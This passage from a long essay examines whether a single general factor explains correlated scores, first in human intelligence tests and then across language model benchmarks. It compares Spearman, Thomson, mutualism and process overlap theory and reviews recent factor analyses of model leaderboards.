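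An example with six tests supports his point. Suppose three are verbal and three are spatial, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The first principal component accounts for 47% of the variance, the same as if all six tests correlated at 0.36. But in the grouped case a second component, the difference between verbal and spatial scores, accounts for another 27%. Someone far above average on the verbal tests and equally far below on the spatial ones gets the same single score as someone who is average on all six. The size of the general factor therefore doesn't show how much information the single score leaves out.

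Thurstone originally treated the primary abilities as uncorrelated, but they turned out to correlate too, and later psychologists put a general factor above them. The American psychologist John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets supported a three-level hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, now the most widely used description, combines Carroll's arrangement with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Its broad abilities include visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, is a narrow ability within fluid reasoning, and psychologists often test it with grids of figures with one missing. Psychologists agree more on the three levels than on how many abilities belong at each. *The inter-association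 between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) describes a version with nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones, while *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) gives 16 broad abilities.

Cattell and Horn's main contribution was to distinguish fluid from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge, while crystallised ability is the capacity to use acquired knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary. In many data sets the fluid factor is almost indistinguishable from the general factor, although Kovacs and Conway note that most studies comparing the two were too small to detect a difference.

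Scores on different kinds of tests can also change separately. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on some tests of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation during the twentieth century, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Fifteen points is one standard deviation on most IQ scales, so after a gain that large, an average person would score at about the 84th percentile of the earlier generation. A single overall score would show a moderate improvement, but not that it was mostly in one kind of ability.

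Cattell's investment theory holds that people build crystallised ability by applying their fluid ability to learning. Burkart and colleagues report considerable support for the theory, but Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, did not find the predicted effect. They tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart, and initial fluid ability did not significantly predict change in crystallised ability, though a year may be too short for the effect to appear.

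The general factor at the top of the hierarchy is optional. A model that lets the broad abilities correlate freely always fits the data at least as well, because adding a general factor only restricts the pattern of correlations. The general factor gives psychologists a simpler description, but they need other evidence to show that it corresponds to anything in the brain.

### What the general factor predicts

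The general factor works well as a summary. Burkart and colleagues report that it predicts outcomes including school achievement, job performance, occupational attainment, social mobility, health and survival better than specific abilities do on their own. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The choice of tests and weights therefore matters much less for people than in the AI indexes described earlier, where adding a few benchmarks changed the leader's margin.

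This is the best practical argument for giving people a single score, and it holds whatever causes the correlations. But it concerns broad outcomes, and an employer choosing a translator or an air traffic controller would still want to know about particular abilities.

### A common cause

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that people differ in one quantity that affects their performance on every test. Spearman suggested that this quantity was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include mental speed, the efficiency of nerve transmission, brain size and the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. If this explanation is right, the correlations between tests should disappear among people who have the same amount of that quantity.

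Researchers have found several influences that might help explain the general factor, but none is large enough to explain it alone. Kovacs and Conway see a promising candidate in the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, which corresponds to 16% of the variance. Several such influences could together have a large effect on all tests, but that would be a weaker claim than Spearman's.

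Some supporters of the general factor do not regard it as an ability. Arthur Jensen, one of the best known, denied that it was a mental process like perception or memory. He thought it reflected a property, such as speed, that affects many separate processes.

### Thomson's sampling theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that Spearman's pattern could arise without anything common to all the tests. He used dice in place of mental abilities, and each of his ten "tests" was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each.

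Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, for 5,220 individual rolls, to represent a class of 36 boys. The resulting correlations passed Spearman's own check for a general factor. Thomson had carefully arranged the overlaps to get this result, so the experiment was a counterexample, not a realistic model of the mind. He wrote that the existence of general ability remained an open question.

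His later sampling theory needed no careful arrangement. He proposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each varying between people by the same amount, and a test score is the sum of the 300 elements the test uses. If a second test also uses 300 elements chosen at random, it will share 30% of the first test's elements, or 90, on average. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of each test, 90 ÷ 300, or 0.3.

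The first principal component of ten such tests would explain about 37% of the variance, as it does in human test scores. Yet it is very unlikely that any of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all ten.

When two tests use different shares of the elements, *p*₁ and *p*₂, their correlation is √(*p*₁ × *p*₂). This equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, a product of two loadings, which is the form Spearman took as evidence of a common function. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

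Tredoux objects that Thomson put general ability into his model at the start, because if every element can help with any test, the elements together are general ability cut into pieces. This objection is partly right. In the example, the average of a person's 1,000 elements correlates with each test at √0.3, or about 0.55, which is also the test's loading on the general factor. The factor therefore measures a real quantity, but that quantity is an average. Two people with the same average can be strong in different elements, and improving one element helps only with the tests that use it.

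Tredoux also argues that the theory doesn't explain how the mind would pick the right elements for a problem and coordinate them. Many hard problems require steps in a particular order, and more elements would not help someone who could not organise the steps. This is a serious gap in sampling as a theory of thinking, but it does not affect Thomson's statistical point that the correlations alone cannot show what caused them.

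### Mutualism

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. They compared the mind to a lake. If clean water helps plants and plants help fish, lakes that do well on one measure will tend to do well on the others, even without a single underlying cause. Similarly, better short-term memory helps children learn strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

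Their model adapts equations that biologists use for interacting species:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, summed over all the other abilities *j*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts its growth. In the main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each have 16 abilities. The abilities' limits are independent and average 3, and every *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.05.

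Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen abilities. Solving the sixteen equations together gives

*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2*T*) ÷ 1.05,

where *T* is the sum of that person's sixteen limits. The average ability reaches 12 instead of 3. Because *T* appears in all sixteen equations, a person with a high limit in any one area gets some benefit in all the others. The correlation between any two finished abilities works out at 0.51, in line with the values near 0.5 in the simulation.

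Van der Maas and colleagues also ran the model without mutual help. The correlations disappeared when the limits on each ability were independent. When the limits were correlated, which represents a common cause, the correlations returned to about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results as well as it had fitted those from mutual help. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those in other groups, the model produced broad abilities as well as a general factor. The positive manifold remained even when nearly a fifth of the interactions were harmful.

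The model also explains why test results in the first three years of life barely predict results at 18. In the model, early differences in the level and growth speed of abilities do not affect their final levels. But the model holds only if real abilities help each other about as much as it assumes, and the simulations cannot show whether they do.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory combines Thomson's idea with research on working memory. According to the theory, tests of every kind require some of the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Each test also requires processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones. As Burgoyne (2022) explains, the executive processes make all tests correlate, and the specific ones make similar tests correlate more strongly.

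One of Kovacs and Conway's examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8, where the choices for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious answer, 16, is not an option. A person has to abandon the doubling rule and find another, for instance that the gaps grow by 2 each time, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the difficulty lies in giving up the first idea. A puzzle made of shapes can also require a person to give up their first idea.

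Unlike Thomson's model, their theory does not let a strong process fully make up for a weak one. The chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of coping with each kind of demand. If a person has a 90% chance of handling a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50% chance of handling its executive demands, the chance of solving it is 45%, and even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore limit a person's score and hide their other strengths.

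This explains two findings that the other accounts explain less directly. Repeating a list of digits backwards requires more control than repeating it forwards, and it has a higher loading on the general factor. The general factor also accounts for more of the variance among people with lower scores. If the bottleneck causes many people in a group to fail, they fail on all kinds of tests, so the tests correlate strongly. Differences in specific abilities are more visible in a group where hardly anyone fails for this reason.

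One objection is that an executive system required by every test is a general ability under another name. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several executive processes, citing low correlations between tests meant to measure them. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, likewise treat the general factor as the result of many overlapping processes. They would compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation without causing them. But the theory still gives a few processes an unusually wide influence, and in that respect it is closer to Spearman's theory than Thomson's was.

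### A description of a group, not of one mind

The general factor, g, describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with the last survivor of a meteor impact, who would still have abilities and limitations but no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. A correlation between vocabulary and mental rotation scores therefore doesn't show that any one person uses the same ability for both tests.

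A process can be essential to a test without affecting the general factor. Some reasoning puzzles require people to tell colours apart. Among people with normal colour vision, this ability explains almost none of the differences in scores, because everyone has enough of it. In a group where many people have impaired colour vision, it could explain a large part of the differences, even though the puzzles and the steps needed to solve them are the same.

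The strength of the factor varies with the group. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) compared Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers who took the same tests between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on eleven of the twelve subtests, but the correlations between subtests did not weaken. The correlations did weaken over the past 20 years in representative samples of Austrians. The air force had selected its recruits for high ability, which may explain the difference.

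*Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) makes a similar distinction between comparing children and following them over time. The general factor robustly summarised the levels children had reached, but it did not by itself organise the changes within each child. *Beyond Structure and Change* also reports that the beneficial effects of processes on one another varied with age and from child to child, and that attention and executive control did not drive development in every period. Mutualism and process overlap theory would both need to allow for this, since their simplest versions give the same processes the same role throughout development.

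### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The four explanations differ in what should happen when one part of the system changes. If there is a common cause, increasing it should raise scores on every test. Under sampling theory, improving some elements should raise a test's scores in proportion to how many of those elements the test uses. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability during childhood should lead to later gains in others. Under process overlap theory, better executive control should help most on tests where it had been limiting performance.

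Some patients with brain damage lose verbal abilities but keep spatial ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway consider this strong evidence against a single ability that every test uses. Van der Maas and colleagues report that critics have used similar cases against sampling theory, because damage to elements that many tests share should impair many tests. Both objections work only against the simplest version of each theory. A common cause such as nerve speed could affect verbal and spatial systems that are otherwise separate, and a sampling theory could let similar tests draw on neighbouring parts of the brain.

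Brain imaging studies link the general factor to regions across the brain, especially in the frontal lobes, rather than to a single place. Kovacs and Conway note that the regions depend partly on which tests the researchers used. These findings count against a single organ of intelligence, but a property of the whole brain could still be a common cause of performance on different tests.

Training would be a more direct test. Burkart and colleagues report that some working memory training has improved general intelligence as well, though not all methods work. It is often unclear whether the training improved working memory itself or taught people better strategies, so the results do not yet support one explanation over another.

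Most recent research follows children over time to test whether a high level in one ability predicts later growth in another. Studies of vocabulary and reasoning in adolescents and in children aged 6 to 8 found effects in both directions, as mutualism predicts. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (2025) examined reasoning and mathematics in German primary school pupils on four occasions and found effects in only one direction. Some pairs of abilities may reinforce each other while others do not. This is compatible with mutualism, but the more pairs lack mutual effects, the less of the positive manifold the model can explain.

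The statistics of such studies are also fragile. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported in 2026 that associative learning and fluid ability strengthened each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the results using simulated data and found the evidence inconclusive. Observation alone cannot easily rule out a third influence, such as good teaching, that improves both abilities at different times. A stronger test would train one ability in a randomly chosen group of children and measure their other abilities over the next several years.

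## The general factor in language model benchmarks

Researchers have repeated Spearman's calculation with language models in place of schoolboys and benchmarks in place of school subjects. The correlations are again positive, and one factor usually accounts for more of the variance than it does in people. That factor is harder to interpret because the models are not a sample from a population. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train most models on overlapping collections of internet text, and work with known benchmarks in mind. These practices could make scores rise together even if the abilities behind them had little in common.

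### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors described the results better than one. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, next-word prediction for 31%, and reasoning for 17%.

The three factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The evidence for exactly three factors is also weak. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their factor model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with barely more language models than tasks. Language models that had instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on the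 reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on next-word prediction (−0.50). A single quantity behind all performance would not produce this pattern, although the tuned models may have differed from the others in further ways.

A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and favoured a single factor. Krakauer reports that it explained about 66% of the variance. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many* that the tests had an average correlation of 0.73 and that the factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled crystallised ability and saw little evidence of fluid ability.

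### Larger and newer data sets

The large first factor has persisted in later studies with more models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

Zhu used a July 2026 copy of the same company's leaderboard. It covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results come from those. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

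The subject of a benchmark seems to make surprisingly little difference to how models rank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

The largest studies use models that anyone can download. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 of them on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Correlations between scores on different kinds of puzzle averaged 0.64 but varied widely. Two kinds that involve recalling the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

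Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard to individual questions. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks, which predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors predicted those answers almost as well but did not explain the correlations between benchmarks.

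Hardy and colleagues note that many entries in these samples are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, so the samples provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. A psychologist who tested 4,000 people from a handful of families would have a similar problem, because relatives share strengths and weaknesses for reasons that may not apply to other people.

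### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Other studies found one, but much of the difference comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

Every principal component has an eigenvalue, which equals the component's variance when every test has a variance of 1. The eigenvalues of twelve tests therefore add up to 12. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 because it accounts for more variance than a single test. But random scores also produce eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are many tests and few models. For 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, Kaiser's rule would typically keep more than a dozen components.

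Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates random scores many times for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. Other rules balance how well the factors fit the data against how many factors there are.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (balances fit and simplicity) | 3 |
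| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 9 | 6 | Kaiser's rule | 2 |
| Krakauer | 9 | 6 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion (balances fit and simplicity) | 4 |

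In the last four rows, the count changes although the data stay the same. Parallel analysis is also strict when the first component is very large. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components together. The second must exceed 1.57, or 64% of that remainder, to pass. It is 0.91, or 37%, which is a large share but well short of the threshold.

The number of factors kept also depends on the number of models. With thousands of models, random eigenvalues stay close to 1, so even a modest second factor can exceed them. This helps explain why Kearns kept five factors under the same rule that left Zhu with one. Finding only one factor in 96 configurations doesn't rule out a second.

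Maimon and colleagues also used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated with each other. Zhu explains that such a method spreads the variance of a strong general factor over several factors, so their eight factors are compatible with an underlying general factor. Maimon and colleagues also say that eight is not the uniquely correct number. The models' profiles across the eight factors are still informative. Two models with nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had substantially different profiles. The factors also did not match the apparent subjects of the tests. Two question-answering benchmarks fell under different factors, and symbolic arithmetic and a summarisation task fell under the same one, perhaps because both demand exactness.

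### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the first dimension into a published scale, the Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues described earlier, in which each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope. Hardly any models have scores on all 39 benchmarks, so a plain average would not work. The index instead links models through the benchmarks they share.

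Suppose benchmark X has difficulty 0, all slopes are 1, and a model's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*))).

- Model P takes only X and scores 73%, so its capability is 1.
- Model Q scores 88% on X, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on benchmark Y, which means that Y has difficulty 2.
- Model R takes only Y and scores 73%, so its capability is 3.

R now ranks above P, although they have no test in common. This comparison is valid only if one dimension is enough to describe the models' capabilities. If Q were unusually bad at the kind of task in Y, Y would look harder than it is, and the estimate of R's capability would be too high. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel, unless those models share the same weakness.

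The index's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with an index of 100. Differences between models are meaningful only in terms of the scores they predict.

According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the scores predicted from this one number match the actual scores well. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component had positive weights on every benchmark and explained about half of the variance, much less than the 79% in Zhu's data. The two analyses used different tests, and Epoch's included games, video and desktop software use as well as text. Epoch's researchers filled gaps in the table by estimating each missing score from the five most similar models, which can make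 the data look more orderly than they are.

### A fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models has already peaked, based on a table of major models released between 2019 and 2025, grouped by period. The results below are from four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First principal component |
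|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension, which separates models that are good at searching for a solution from models that are good at recalling what they learned in training.

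The 64% figure can't support this, because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component must take a large share of the variance whatever the tests measure. With four unrelated tests, it would typically take roughly 60%. When Krakauer shuffled the scores in the group of seven to remove any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. The group of four was too small for this check, and Krakauer describes its second factor as suggestive only. In every group large enough to test, parallel analysis kept one factor.

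When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, a small drop. This method is also poor at detecting a drop, because the early models stay in the calculation and the gap between them and the later models dominates it.

Krakauer's better evidence comes from comparing the two middle periods on five benchmarks, the fifth of which is a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven models in each period have complete results, and the first component's share drops from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, for instance by training some models for programming.

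### How a narrower spread lowers correlations

A drop of this size could also occur without any specialisation. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a common ability and something specific to that benchmark, and the specific part always has a variance of 1. If the common ability has a variance of 9 across a group of models, any two benchmarks correlate at 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. With five benchmarks, the first component then accounts for 92% of the variance.

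In a group whose common ability is spread only half as widely, the variance of that ability is a quarter as large, or 2.25. The correlation falls to 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 0.69, and the first component's share drops to 75%. Each model's scores still depend on the common ability in the same way, but the models differ less in that ability, so the specific parts account for a larger share of the differences between their scores.

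This may well have happened between Krakauer's two periods. The earlier one includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete results. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores bunch together as they approach 100%. Specialisation could have contributed too. To separate the two explanations, Krakauer would need to compare groups of models with the same spread of overall ability, using tests on which no model scores close to 100%.

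Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will correlate more strongly when their results span several years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A data set that runs from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would show a large general factor even if this year's leading models had quite different strengths.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and looked at what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were now negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off, in which progress on some abilities comes at the expense of others, but most of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, which produces an average correlation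 of about −0.25 even without a trade-off.

After the first component was removed, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. These correlations may reflect narrower abilities, like those below the general factor in people, but they describe only the small part of the variance that the first component did not explain.

### Adjusting for size

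One explanation of the general factor is that it measures model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores on different tests will correlate positively in a sample that mixes large and small models.

Kearns tested this by using an S-shaped curve to predict each puzzle score from the number of parameters, then correlating the prediction errors. The average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If all pairs of puzzles correlated equally, this would lower the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to 51%. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but models that do better than their size predicts on one puzzle still tend to do so on others.

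Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for scale, but the results don't support such a strong conclusion. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on the largest factor, which leaves more than half unexplained. That factor accounted for 72% of the variance the puzzles share in the simplest analysis, while the largest factor in the model that includes size accounted for only 41%. The drop need not be due to the adjustment for size, because the share also fell to 41% when Kearns only converted the scores to a different scale and left size out.

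Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters, whereas most of the factors specific to one benchmark hardly changed. The main exception was a test of broad knowledge, on which larger models did better than the general factor alone would predict. Training choices had more specific effects. Models tuned on instructions scored much higher on the factor for following instructions and lower on the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about stories and puzzles.

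A correlation with model size does not settle whether the general factor is a real ability. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, age predicts performance on every test, and Spearman adjusted his pupils' examination ranks for age. The older children really could do more, so the adjustment also removed real differences in ability. Similarly, a larger network may be better at many tasks because its size gives it some ability common to them. Adjusting for size shows how much the scores vary together among models of equal size, but not how size affects the scores.

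### Adjusting for release date

Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading models, so the studies of those models adjust for release date instead. This adjustment removes the part of each benchmark score that the date predicts. It therefore accounts for everything that improves with time, including size, training data and training methods.

Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of the five benchmarks over time. The date accounted for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic and 72% in graduate science, and scores rose by between 9 and 34 percentage points a year. With these trends removed, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the trend for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. This is stronger evidence for a common dimension than the original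 90%, although it comes from only 19 models.

Zhu made the same adjustment with more models and a plan fixed in advance. Zhu extracted three factors and calculated the first factor's share of the variance that all three explained. Release date predicted about half of the variation in scores on the first factor. The adjustment lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 percentage points. The plan required a fall of at least 15 points, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed.

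The uncertainty matters more than the near miss. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the threshold. The fall was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each underlying model once, and 16.5 points among the 58 models with known training computation. The threshold was also based on a mistake, which Zhu later acknowledged. Zhu had taken Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% to be the effect of adjusting for size.

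Parallel analysis still kept a single factor after the adjustment. But that factor partly reflects release date, so the 79.4% overstates how useful it is for choosing between models released in the same month. Zhu recommends comparing such models within one release window.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Counting factors is one way to test whether a single score is enough. Another is to hide a benchmark's results and check whether several scores predict them better than one does. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tasks, which companies might consult when buying a model.

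For each of the four benchmarks, Zhu summarised the other eleven in two ways, as a simple average and as three factor scores. Zhu fitted the prediction formula on four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every configuration had been used for testing. The main method was ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and penalises large weights.

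The simple average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. The gain is small, but it is larger than chance would explain and removes about a sixth of the error left by the average. Two, four or five factors also did better than the average. The three factors did better than the average on seven of the other eight benchmarks too, so the extra information is not limited to professional work. The four professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand.

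The result reversed when Zhu used random forests and gradient boosting, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. With these methods, three factors predicted all four hidden benchmarks worse than the average did. Both methods were less accurate than ridge regression, and 96 configurations are few for methods this flexible, so the linear result is more reliable. However, the advantage of three factors depends on the choice of method, so it is not strong evidence for several broad abilities.

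Another, more modest explanation for the gain is that two of the benchmarks are closely related. When Zhu hid one version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, a harder set of tasks from the same family remained among the eleven predictors. A three-factor model can give extra weight to a closely related benchmark, which a simple average cannot do. Zhu notes that hiding all four professional benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test, though the harder Terminal-Bench set would still have been among the predictors.

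Still, the experiment shows that a single score can leave out useful information even when one factor passes the usual statistical test. But a buyer who wants only a rough ranking loses little by using the average.

### Shared training data

Most language models learn from much the same internet text, but data that all the models share cannot produce the general factor. The factor is based on correlations between benchmark scores, and these come from differences between models. Normal colour vision could not produce correlations in the earlier example for the same reason.

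Differences in the amount or quality of training data could produce a general factor. A developer who collects twice as much text will probably collect more law, more chemistry and more computer code, so the model improves in all three, even if learning law didn't help it with chemistry. Leaked test questions could have a similar effect if some developers are more careless than others about keeping many benchmarks out of their training text.

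### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities and the scores still rise together.

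Suppose four companies release models on the same day, with training budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. In the contingent world, each company spends half its budget on coding and half on law. In the deep world, each company spends its whole budget on a single general ability. In both worlds, the models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding and the same on law, so the two tables of scores are identical and the correlation between coding and law is 1. Adjusting for release date changes nothing, because all the models have the same date.

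As with Spearman's common function and Thomson's many small elements, the scores alone cannot decide between the two explanations.

Epoch's second component may be a clue. It had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model operates software or does office tasks, and negative weights for benchmarks of video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

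Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act as agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight partly because the component was only borderline statistically significant. A developer's successive models also share data and methods, so five Claude models are not five independent observations. A deep world could also contain some specialisation, as long as the common ability accounted for most of the differences between models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not apply to their successors.

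Epoch thinks developers' spending would be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvement produced the same gains. But specialised training could also improve performance elsewhere, in which case the spending would be consistent with either a single general ability or many separate ones.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the deep world, a model that gets better at the tasks developers train it on should also get better at tasks they left out. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately. All of a model's capabilities could still improve for years, but only while developers have the resources to work on every one.

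Epoch proposes testing an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, to see whether it follows the general dimension. Outsiders cannot easily tell which skills qualify because they cannot see the training data. In a partial example of such a test, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09.

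That looks like an ability outside the general factor, but with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Even a precise estimate near zero would not rule out a deep ability, because some models misread the pictures, which could have hidden how well they reason. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves.

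## How the tasks a system is selected on shape its abilities

Four features of a selection process determine which abilities it produces: which tasks it tests, how often each task comes up, whether a single failure eliminates the system or is averaged with its other results, and how much learning transfers between tasks. Transfer also depends on the learner, but it is included here because it determines whether a system can become good at something it never practised.

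If a school averages its pupils' marks, a pupil can neglect French and make up for the poor mark with an excellent one in mathematics. But a learner driver who runs a red light fails the test however well they park, so learners can't neglect traffic lights.

Frequency matters in both cases. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that the coding agents of the time did well on standard code, which is all over the internet, but kept misunderstanding one of his own projects because he had written it in an unusual way. A task's influence on training also depends on the size of the adjustments it produces in the model. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which every task was sampled equally often, yet the adjustments for arithmetic were up to 5.7 times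 as large as those for other tasks.

### Karpathy's argument about animals and language models

In a post from November 2025, Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, argues that differences in selection explain why language models are more jagged than animals. The argument has three premises:

1. Animals face many kinds of task, and some of these come from other animals that are actively trying to beat them.
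2. An animal that fails at any of these tasks may die.
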